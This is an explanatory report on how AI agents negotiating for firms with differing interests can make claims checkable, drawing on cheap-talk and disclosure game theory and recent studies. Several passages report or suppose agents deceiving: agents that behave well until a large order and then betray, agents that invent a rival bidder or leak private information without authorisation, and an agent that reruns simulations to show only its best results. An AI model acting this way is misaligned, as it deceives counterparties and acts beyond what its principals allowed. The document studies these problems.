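# Verifiable communication among AI agents with divergent goals

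## What is verifiable communication between AI agents?

Verifiable communication is the exchange of statements and promises that the other side can check rather than take on trust. An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, either its own or one it was given. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Verifiable communication has become a practical subject because agents have started to deal with people and firms whose interests differ from their principals'. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents from the company Pactum that already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers, but the study treats agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues,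 2026) points out that consumer assistants such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are moving into everyday buying. When two agents negotiate a deal, one can often gain by misleading the other.

### The unknown supplier

A manufacturer sends its agent to find a component, and the agent of a supplier it has never dealt with replies. This is the opening example used by CCTI, a Cambridge-led research centre on cryptographic trust that the British agency ARIA funds through its Scaling Trust programme. The supplier's agent claims that its parts meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound, but the records that would show whether these claims are true are confidential. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) adds that the manufacturer's agent might be talking to a fraudster who is selling something else or has nothing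 to sell.

Suppose the supplier's agent also promises delivery by 1 March and says it is bargaining in good faith, meaning that it wants a deal that suits both firms and is not, for instance, negotiating only to learn the manufacturer's production plans.

The supplier has *private information* about its parts, meaning things it knows and the manufacturer does not. The agent that makes a claim is the *sender* and the agent that acts on it is the *receiver*. The roles swap during the conversation. The supplier wants to know whether the manufacturer is a serious buyer, and on that point the manufacturer's agent is the sender.

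When an agent says "Our parts meet your specification", it makes a factual claim that is already true or false. Someone with access could check it by measuring a sample or reading the test logs. The obstacles are access, cost and secrecy. Firms today address them by using certification bodies or flying someone out to inspect the factory, which Kleppmann calls slow and expensive.

"We will deliver by 1 March" is a claim about a future action, so even full access to the supplier's agent would not let the manufacturer verify it today. The agent may be sincere and still drop the order in February when a better customer appears. The manufacturer can check whether the supplier has bound itself to the promise, for example with a deposit that it forfeits if the parts are late. This is a commitment problem rather than an information problem, and it can prevent a deal even when nobody is hiding anything.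 *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on teaching artificial agents to make binding offers, makes the same distinction.

"We bargain in good faith" is a claim about the agent's goals, and it is the hardest of the three to check. It can't be tested by measuring a sample or by waiting for a set date. Good conduct so far is weak evidence, since an agent that plans to cheat on a large order has good reason to behave well on the small ones before it. Reid and colleagues call this pattern last-mile betrayal. A direct check would have to examine what produces the agent's behaviour, whether that is its instructions, its training or its internal workings. The claim is still useful because goals also govern what the agent will do in situations that no contract covers.

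A claim of one of these three kinds can stand in for a claim of another. For example, "We have put 10,000 dollars in escrow, and you get it if we are late" is a claim about a present fact, but it serves as a promise. Much of verification consists of replacing a claim that nobody can check with one that the receiver can. A substitute is often easy to find for a promise, but it is much less clear what could replace a claim about goals.

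On their own, all three claims are *cheap talk*: messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. Reid and colleagues use the term for a lie about one's bargaining position. Game theorists use it more broadly, to include honest remarks that the receiver can't tell from lies. A *verifiable claim* is one that the receiver can check, with some effort and some reliability. Verifiability comes in degrees. A test that catches nine bad batches in ten may be good enough for door handles but not for brake discs. A *commitment* is a restriction on an agent's own future actions that others can rely on.

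### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether an agent should believe a message depends on what the sender would gain by sending it, which depends on how the receiver will respond. Game theory handles this circularity with the idea of an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies (one per agent) where no agent could do better by changing only its own. For example, driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily a good outcome for the agents.

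The standard example of a bad one is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the supplier can make the parts properly or cut corners, and the manufacturer can pay in full or find a pretext to withhold part of the payment. Each must decide before seeing what the other has done. For each of them, the decent action is "cooperate" and the other is "defect". Each cell below lists the supplier's payoff first.

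| | Manufacturer cooperates | Manufacturer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Supplier defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the manufacturer cooperates, the supplier gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the manufacturer defects, the supplier gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The supplier does better by defecting either way, and so does the manufacturer. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have gotten by cooperating.

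Talking beforehand does not help, even if the agents believe each other. If the manufacturer's agent is certain that the supplier will cooperate, it still does best by defecting, which gets it 5 instead of 3. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore not make the agents cooperate. The deal requires something that changes what they will do.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for cooperation among artificial agents, arranges situations on a scale by how far the agents' interests agree. At one end are games of common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the other's. At the other end is pure conflict, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Pure conflict between two players is usually modeled as a *constant-sum* game, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. Everything in between has mixed motives, including the prisoner's dilemma.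 Its payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on the outcome, so the two agents have something to win or lose together.

In practice, the great majority of cases fall in the middle of the scale. Two players with two options each can face 144 different games, if games are distinguished only by the order in which each player ranks the outcomes. In the vast majority of these games, the players have some interest in common.

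Agents have divergent goals when they rank at least some outcomes differently, though they can still both gain from cooperating. If the parts are worth $100 to the manufacturer and cost the supplier $60 to make, there is a gain of $40 to share, and both firms want the trade to happen. But bargaining over the price is a constant-sum game, since every dollar more for one firm is a dollar less for the other. In the same conversation, the supplier's agent therefore has reason to reveal that the parts fit, if they do, and to conceal the lowest price the supplier would accept.

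The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller both have this second sort of secret, private information about what the deal is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes through if both must be willing to take part and to answer truthfully. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experimental study of bargaining between language models, uses this theorem as part of its background.

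Checkable claims are most useful in the middle of the scale, where agents have mixed motives. A sender there may badly want the receiver to believe something true but have no way to convince it by talking. When agents have common interests, plain talk is usually enough, provided that they understand each other's words. In a constant-sum game, whatever the receiver gains from a message, the sender loses on average, so the sender generally has no reason to make itself believable.

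### Authentication is not verification

Much of the technology called "verifiable" establishes who sent a message, which is *authentication*. Only a check on whether the message is true should be called *verification*.

The W3C, the web's standards body, maintains a format for verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements such as a diploma or a safety certificate. Its *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) lists all but two documents in the format's family as finished web standards. But its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that "verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". If the supplier's agent presents a signed certificate of conformity, the manufacturer's agent can establish that a particular laboratory issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The parts may still be the wrong size, for example because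 the laboratory was careless or the supplier sent it an unusually good sample.

Authentication means the recipient must judge the laboratory instead of the supplier, by asking how the laboratory would know and what it would lose if it were wrong. That can be progress. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about shared logs in which each firm signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature does not prove that an action took place, but it shows that the firm vouched for the entry, so an injured party later knows whom to blame. Reputation also requires authenticated identity, because an agent that can return under a new name has no reputation to lose. Identity protocols for agents provide this but do not establish whether a message is true.

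A claim can also be verified without authenticating its source. If an anonymous stranger states the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Likewise, the manufacturer can measure a sample part with its own gauge, though this verifies only that part. Promises are different, because an anonymous promise binds no one. For a claim about goals, even knowing the speaker's identity for certain helps little. The manufacturer's agent may know exactly which company it is dealing with but not which program is bargaining or what instructions that program has received.

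### Whose incentives?

So far "the supplier" has meant both the firm and its agent, as if the two wanted the same thing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes the "vertical" problem, between a human principal and the machine meant to serve it, from the "horizontal" problem, between several principals with different preferences. Verifiable communication is mostly about the horizontal problem, but the vertical one often complicates it.

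Reid and colleagues describe a "specification-execution gap" between what a principal meant by an instruction and how its agent interprets it when acting. For example, a supplier may have sincerely promised to deal fairly, but if its agent takes "get the best price" to include inventing a rival bidder, the promise is broken without anyone at the firm having decided to break it. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that were told to cooperate while acting for users with conflicting goals. The conflict often led the agents to deceive the other side or disclose private information, though no one had authorised either.

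The developer, the company that trained the model, also has a stake. It wants a product that a great many principals will buy, and that may require a temperament that suits a particular principal badly. Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce, a business-software company, had buyer and seller agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. Agents that received information about the other side's priorities identified them with over 70% accuracy but used this knowledge poorly. Sellers gave away the buyers' preferred models, colours and interiors while final prices moved by less than $1,000. When sellers knew the buyer's priorities, they got worse outcomes, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. Venkit and colleagues attribute this to the agreeableness that developers train into their models, which is plausible, though comparing informed and uninformed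 agents cannot by itself show it. *Used Car Salesbots?* similarly found that agents with private information made softer opening offers and conceded more, so the information did not get them a better price.

A developer's model may also represent both parties to a deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. A company in that position has some reason to train its models to be honest even when one principal would profit from a lie. An agent may therefore tell the truth because of its training, even when nothing in the deal rewards it for doing so. The receiver benefits from this only if it can tell that it is dealing with such an agent.

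Game theory gives each player a single payoff. If an agent serves its principal perfectly, the same payoff describes both of them. For any other agent, the claim that it has an incentive to be honest is incomplete unless it specifies whether honesty advances the agent's own objective, benefits the firm that deployed it, or benefits the company that trained it.

An agent has an incentive to adopt a mechanism that makes its claims checkable if it expects to do better with the mechanism than without it, given how the other agents will respond in each case. The question is what must be true of the agents' goals, their design and the available enforcement for them to have this incentive.

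An agent's incentive to make a commitment depends largely on how others will respond, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose that both sides would otherwise defect, for 1 each, and that the supplier's agent can visibly bind itself to cooperate. The manufacturer's agent sees this and defects, so the manufacturer gets 5 and the supplier gets 0. The supplier's agent therefore has no incentive to make this commitment, even though it would be perfectly credible. Now suppose the supplier's agent can instead make an equally checkable commitment to cooperate if and only if the manufacturer's agent does. The manufacturer's agent then chooses between 3 and 1, so it cooperates, and the supplier also gets 3. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives this kind of conditional commitment as a way out of the dilemma.

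The same test applies to claims about facts. Suppose the parts are worth 100 to the manufacturer and cost 60 to make, and half of all unknown suppliers offer cheap copies worth nothing. A manufacturer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most 50, the average value. The honest supplier won't sell at that price, so only the copies remain and the manufacturer is better off buying nothing. If a reliable test costs the honest supplier 5 and lets it sell at 80, it makes 15 instead of nothing, and the manufacturer gains 20. If the manufacturer's agent cannot read the test report, or ignores it, the honest supplier loses 5. The same calculation is not yet possible for the claim of good faith, because nobody has said what the supplier's agent would hand over for inspection, what it would cost, or how often the inspection would be wrong.

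## How far can agents with different goals believe unverified messages?

A test that costs the supplier 5 is a waste of money if the manufacturer's agent would have believed the supplier anyway. The value of verification therefore depends on how much the two agents could have learned from each other just by talking.

An agent can sometimes believe an unverified message even from a sender that would lie whenever it benefited from lying. The receiver acts on the message, and that action affects the sender too. If a misinformed receiver would do something bad for both of them, the sender has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that unverified messages can't be believed at all because lying takes no more effort than telling the truth.

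### When talk is enough

In Farrell and Rabin's example, a firm is hiring Sally for one of two jobs. The demanding job suits someone of high ability and the easy job suits someone of low ability, but only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low ability, she can tell the firm her ability and the firm can believe her. Her claim is *self-signaling*, meaning that she wants the firm to believe it if and only if it is true. But if the demanding job pays so much better that Sally wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

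The supplier's claims also differ in whether they are self-signaling. "Our parts have metric threads" is self-signaling if handling a returned shipment would cost the supplier more than losing the sale. "Our parts meet your specification" is not self-signaling if the manufacturer would discover a fault only after paying. "We bargain in good faith" is hardly ever self-signaling, because an agent that bargains in bad faith has at least as much reason to say it.

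To be credible, a promise must also be *self-committing*, meaning that the speaker will want to keep it if the listener believes it. Suppose two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and nothing or less if they miss each other. Susan says she is going to the second good restaurant. Her message is self-signaling because she would not want Roberto to believe it if she were going elsewhere. It is also self-committing because, if he believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too. Roberto can therefore believe her without proof or a contract. Without talking, they might both have gone to the station because it is the obvious meeting place, and gotten only 1 each.

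Agents often play games of pure coordination, where their interests align, such as when they settle on a file format, a currency or a delivery slot. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate isn't credible, because an agent that plans to defect would make the same promise, and defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does.

### Uninformative equilibria

Even when Sally has every reason to be truthful, there is an equilibrium in which she conveys nothing. If the firm ignores what she says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, the firm is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this *babbling*, and every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium.

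Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for people who share a language to treat each other's messages as meaningless. They assume that a listener normally starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want them to believe it. A message can then fail because it isn't credible, but not because the listener refuses to understand it. Rationality alone doesn't imply that listeners behave this way. The assumption looks reasonable for two language models trained on the same human text, but less safe if buyers program their agents to disregard every unsigned claim from a stranger. Suppliers' agents would then have no reason to word such claims carefully, so the buyers would be right to ignore them.

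In a two-player constant-sum game, agents that play well gain nothing by exchanging messages. Suppose the payoffs always add up to 100 and that, without any talk, good play gives one agent 40 on average and the other 60. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, each agent can guarantee itself that average no matter what the other does. If they talk first, each can still secure the same average by sending a meaningless message, ignoring the one it receives and playing as before. Since there are only 100 to share, neither can get more if the other plays well. A gullible agent can get less, and the other agent then gains what it loses.

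Haggling over a price is constant-sum only if the sale is certain. When the deal can fall through, the buyer and seller share an interest in saving it, so talk can affect the outcome. Farrell and Rabin cite two 1989 papers that show cheap talk having this effect in bargaining.

### Partial belief: the Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of such mixed cases. Suppose the supplier's agent knows the share *s* of the manufacturer's yearly demand that the supplier's factory can handle well. The manufacturer knows only that *s* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The supplier's agent sends a free message, and the manufacturer then places an order of size *a*.

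The manufacturer wants *a* to equal *s*. The supplier wants a somewhat larger order, *s* + *b*, but not an enormous one, since it would then have to pay for overtime and late deliveries. The number *b* is the sender's *bias*, and both sides know it. Each agent loses the square of the distance between the actual order and its own ideal:

manufacturer's payoff = −(a − s)²

supplier's payoff = −(a − s − b)²

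Exact claims don't work here. If the bias is 0.12 and the manufacturer believes whatever number it is given, a supplier with a capacity of 0.50 will claim 0.62. If the manufacturer learns to subtract 0.12, the supplier will claim 0.74, and it can offset any other fixed discount in the same way. Vague claims can work because, if the manufacturer only distinguishes "small" from "large", a small supplier that exaggerates gets an order much too big for it and may prefer to tell the truth.

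To find out how vague the agents must be, we can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and let the message report only which interval contains *s*. The manufacturer's best order is then the average capacity in the reported interval, which is its midpoint. For two neighboring intervals, one from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*, the best orders are (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2.

A supplier exactly on the boundary *y* must be indifferent between these two orders. If it preferred the larger one, so would suppliers just below the boundary, and they would claim to be in the upper interval. The boundary supplier's ideal order is y + b, so this must lie halfway between the two orders it can get:

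y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. Large suppliers have to be vaguer than small ones because exaggerators make large claims. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

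With a bias of 0.12, this expression is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so the agents can use at most two. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. The supplier can say "between 0 and 0.26" and get an order of 0.13, or "between 0.26 and 1" and get an order of 0.63. A supplier at 0.20 would like an order of 0.32, so it would exaggerate slightly if it could. With only these two messages, telling the truth gets it an order that is 0.19 too small, and lying gets it one that is 0.31 too large, so it tells the truth.

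Two intervals are possible only when the bias b is below 0.25. At 0.25, the lower interval has zero length. Even a supplier with no capacity wants an order of 0.25, so it is equally well off with an order of 0 or 0.5. With any larger bias, it strictly prefers 0.5. No supplier admits to having little capacity, so the manufacturer orders 0.5 whatever it hears.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculated the receiver's expected loss for several biases. The loss is 0.0833 without any information, and talk reduces it to 0.0352 when the bias is 0.12. The last column below gives these reductions as percentages.

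| Bias | Most intervals possible | Share of the manufacturer's expected loss that talk removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

The remainder is the most a perfect test of capacity could add. With a bias of 0.01, it is 4% of the loss, which will seldom justify an inspection.

Vagueness hurts the supplier too. Since the manufacturer's orders are right on average, the supplier's expected loss always equals the manufacturer's plus b². Averaged over its possible capacities, the supplier would therefore gain as much from a free and perfect proof as the manufacturer would. Once it knows its capacity, however, it may prefer to be vague. For example, a supplier at 0.05 prefers the vague message, which gets it an order of 0.13.

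Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired the proof, so the theorem stands. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the finest division, because coarser ones are also equilibria, down to babbling. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the finest division before the sender learns its information, which gives some reason to expect it.

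### Aumann's argument about promises

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a promise that looks like Susan's but may be no more believable than one in the prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose to hunt either stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
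| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. Hunting rabbits is much safer, because hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 7/8 sure that the other will join in. Two firms deciding whether to retool for a joint product could be in the same position.

Suppose Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise either way. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

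Farrell and Rabin agree that the argument has force but suspect that talking will do a good deal to get the hunters to choose the stag. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if Artemis chooses her plan before she chooses her words. But if she speaks first, she can then reason that Calliope probably believed her, which makes the stag her best choice.

Charness tested this on people in Barcelona, mostly students, using similar payoffs. One player in each pair sent the other a written note saying what they intended to play. Both players made the "stag" choice in 86% of cases when the sender wrote the note before choosing, 38% when the sender chose before writing it, and 16% when there were no notes. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether people were just reluctant to break a written promise. In that game, 79% of the notes announced cooperation, but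 only 10% of the choices were cooperative.

So Aumann's argument is a poor guide to how people behave when they talk before choosing, although the 38% figure is shaky. It averages over six groups of players, of which two settled almost entirely on stag, two settled almost entirely on rabbits, and two stayed mixed. The format may also matter. In an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, both players sent messages at once, and they chose stag only 42% of the time. It is uncertain how these results carry over to AI agents. An agent that works out its whole plan before writing a message is closer to the sender who chose first, and talk helped least in that condition.

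A small penalty would make Artemis's promise believable. If she lost 2 for breaking her word, a false promise would get her at most 6, less than the 7 she can get by promising nothing and hunting rabbits.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The manufacturer in the Crawford–Sobel model knows the supplier's bias, and so knows the other agent's goals. Suppose instead that half of all suppliers' agents have no bias, the other half have a bias of 0.6, and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. The biased agents always make the highest claim. In the most informative equilibrium, the manufacturer fully believes every claim below 0.59, because only unbiased agents make such claims, and orders 0.59 in response to any higher claim. That is the average capacity of the suppliers who make high claims, who include all the biased ones and the unbiased ones above 0.59. An unbiased supplier that could handle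 0.9 gets an order of only 0.59 because the manufacturer can't distinguish it from the biased ones.

Talk then removes about 31% of the manufacturer's expected loss. If the manufacturer could check the agents' goals, but still not their capacity, it could believe everything the unbiased agents say and ignore the others, which would remove 50%. So checking goals can be valuable even when it reveals nothing about the facts. An agent's claim to be unbiased can't replace this check, since biased agents would make the same claim.

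The model also allows only one message. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that a further round of conversation can get more information across. A neutral mediator can also help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that the best mediator filters what it hears and deliberately adds noise. If the mediator sometimes reports a small supplier as a large one, a supplier loses less by admitting that it is small. The manufacturer knows this and responds to "large" with a more modest order, so the supplier also gains less from lying. Goltsman and colleagues found that direct talk does as well as mediation if and only if the conflict is low. When the conflict is greater, a mediator can improve communication without verifying anything, provided both sides trust it to garble the messages as agreed.

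The manufacturer can consult a second informed sender and compare the two reports, but a disagreement doesn't prove that either sender lied, because honest senders also disagree if they observe the facts with some error. Lu (2017) required equilibria to be robust to such errors and found that information again comes through only partially, in intervals. The best senders to consult have small biases in opposite directions. For example, the manufacturer might ask both the supplier and an insurer that pays for late deliveries and would therefore prefer a slightly smaller order.

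The last assumption is that the sender doesn't mind lying, but people often seem to mind. Farrell and Rabin mention a 1995 experiment in which people who could talk while bargaining achieved more of the gains from trade than the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem allows for purely self-interested players. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues used as senders also revealed far more than they would in equilibrium.

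*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives the sender a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie. In the resulting equilibrium, nearly every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts for it, so it isn't fooled. Senders have to keep exaggerating, because a supplier that stated its true capacity would look smaller than it is. The receiver can work out low values exactly, but senders with high values bunch together at the top. As the cost of lying grows, the exaggeration fades and the outcome approaches truth-telling. The cost can come from conscience or from penalties imposed when a random audit exposes a false report, so a manufacturer that inspects only a few suppliers can make the claims of all of them more informative.

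## When does an agent gain by proving what it says?

The audits in Kartik's model penalize lying. Some suppliers can attach proof to a claim, such as a test log that the manufacturer's agent can check. Such a supplier can't lie about anything the log covers, so it only has to decide whether to show the log or keep quiet. The better option depends on what the manufacturer concludes about suppliers that keep quiet.

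### Unraveling

Suppose the quality of a supplier's parts is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and the manufacturer pays one dollar for each point of quality it expects. The supplier knows the quality and can prove it for free.

If no supplier proves anything, the manufacturer pays the average, 50. A supplier with a quality of 80 then loses 30 by staying silent, so it shows its log, as does every other supplier above 50. The silent suppliers now range from 0 to 50, with an average of 25. Once the manufacturer realizes this, it pays them only 25, so the suppliers between 25 and 50 show their logs too. The price for silent suppliers then falls to 12.5, and after ten rounds in all it is about 0.05. Economists call this process *unraveling*. It continues until nearly every supplier discloses, because in any group of silent suppliers some are better than the group's average and would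 gain by disclosing.

The agents don't have to go through these rounds, since the manufacturer can work out the end point in advance. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says that a box contains at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. This holds even without competition, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist that will never see the buyer again and so has the strongest motive to mislead. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and proves that the seller's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

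Free proof can therefore achieve much more than talk. In the Crawford–Sobel example, where the supplier wanted a somewhat larger order than it could handle well, talk conveyed nothing once the bias reached 0.25. If the supplier can prove its capacity, it will do so however large its bias is. The manufacturer would take silence to mean that the supplier has no capacity, and the supplier would rather get an order that is a little too small than no order.

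The argument has four main premises:

- Proof is free.
- The receiver knows that the sender has it.
- The receiver draws the skeptical conclusion from silence.
- Every sender wants the receiver to think better of it.

### When proof is costly

Suppose the test costs the supplier 10. Let T be the quality at which a supplier is indifferent between taking the test and staying silent. The silent suppliers then range from 0 to T, so their parts are worth T/2 on average, and the manufacturer pays T/2 to any supplier that stays silent. A supplier at T that takes the test gets T − 10. The two must be equal:

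T − 10 = T/2

This gives T = 20, so suppliers below 20 stay silent and get 10 each. The threshold is always twice the cost of the test, so at a cost of 50 nobody takes it.

Every sender may disclose even when disclosure is costly, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs*. Suppose the cost is 10% of what the parts are worth, as it might be if an insurer vouches for them and charges by value. A supplier with quality x keeps 0.9x if it discloses. If silence earns some amount P, the silent suppliers are those with 0.9x below P. Their quality ranges from 0 to P/0.9, so their parts are worth at most P/1.8 on average. That is less than P, so the manufacturer is overpaying and will lower its price. The same is true of any positive P, so unraveling is complete. In this example, that happens whenever the fee is less than half the value of the parts. A flat fee, by contrast,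 protects bad suppliers because it can exceed everything they would gain by disclosing.

The fixed-cost version doesn't fit real companies well, because their managers often announce bad news they could have withheld. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that disclosure costs were high on average, varied widely and were known only to the managers. If costs vary this way, a manager with bad news and a low cost may disclose while one with better news and a high cost does not. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, suggests other reasons to disclose bad news, including avoiding lawsuits and building a reputation for openness.

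### When the sender may have no proof

Silence looks suspicious only if the receiver knows that the sender has something to show. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers hold back information that their firms could reveal at no cost. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

Take 200 suppliers, of which 100 have a test log and 100 don't, and suppose that a supplier without a log can't prove that it has none. The parts of the suppliers without logs are worth 50 on average. Suppose the suppliers with logs hide them if their quality is below T. There are about T such suppliers, and their parts are worth T/2 on average. The average for everyone who stays silent is therefore

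(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T)

A supplier with quality exactly T is indifferent between showing its log and withholding it if this average equals T. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T = 10,000, so T is about 41.4. Every supplier that has a log but whose quality is below this threshold withholds the log, which makes it look the same as a supplier that has none.

If a share p of the suppliers has no log, the same calculation gives T = 100√p/(1 + √p). Silence also earns this amount.

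| Share of suppliers without a log | Quality below which the others hide theirs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

Even if only one supplier in a hundred lacks a log, the worst 9% of the others can stay silent. At the other end of the table, where only a tenth of suppliers have adopted a new proof technology, a silent supplier still earns 49, almost as much as if the technology didn't exist. Good suppliers gain by adopting it early, but the others have little reason to follow until it is common. The same applies to claims about goals. While hardly any agent can prove that it bargains in good faith, an agent that offers no proof gives no cause for suspicion.

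The two obstacles reinforce each other. If half the suppliers have no log and showing one costs 10, an equation in Bertomeu and colleagues gives a threshold of about 52, so only a quarter of all suppliers disclose anything.

News from another source can lead a sender to reveal evidence it was hiding. Suppose the manufacturer hears from another customer that the parts are in the bottom half of the range. If half the suppliers have logs and can show them at no cost, the quality above which they do so drops from 41 to about 21. A supplier with a quality of 30, which was better off silent before, now shows its log to prove that its parts are better than the manufacturer would otherwise assume. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that managers who do this reveal that they had been withholding information.

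The receiver may also be unsure how much evidence the sender has. Milgrom's proof makes the strong assumption that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An agent that can rerun a quick simulation may run it twenty times and show only the best three results. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in earlier work is that unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that it has no more. A supplier could avoid the problem by registering each test before running it, so that the manufacturer knows how many results to expect.

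### How the receiver responds

If receivers don't treat silence as a bad sign, senders with bad news can profit by staying silent. Suppose a quarter of manufacturers naively pay 50 to a silent supplier, while the rest pay what silent suppliers' parts are worth on average, T/2. A supplier that doesn't know which kind of manufacturer it faces expects 50/4 + (3/4)(T/2) from silence. Setting this equal to T gives a threshold of 20, the same as when proof costs 10. The naive manufacturers pay 50 for parts worth 10 on average.

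People can be too trusting when someone withholds information. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders could reveal or withhold a fact but not lie about it. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders had less incentive to disclose than the theory predicts. Researchers have begun to test language models in similar games, including in *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) and *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026). *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* finds that agents that don't explain themselves in a checkable way tend to get turned down in unclear cases.

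A receiver can be perfectly skeptical and still learn little if it has only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies this case. Suppose the manufacturer must buy at a fixed price of 60 or not buy. It won't buy from an average supplier, whose parts are worth 50. But a supplier may be able to prove that its quality is at least 20 without revealing more. Parts between 20 and 100 are worth 60 on average, so this proof is just enough to persuade the manufacturer to buy. Every supplier above 20 can make a sale with this proof, and a supplier at 95 gains nothing by being more precise, so the manufacturer pays 60 for some parts worth 25.

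How much evidence the receiver can take in also matters. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of the seller's data, so the seller shows the most favorable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. AI agents may do better than human buyers here because they can read thousands of test results in the time a person needs to read one page.

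### When "better" has no fixed meaning

Skepticism works against a supplier of parts because the receiver has an obvious worst case to assume. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) extends the idea to senders that don't simply want to look better. The receiver can sustain full disclosure by attributing any vague message to a "worst case type", a possible sender of that message that no other possible sender would want to be mistaken for.

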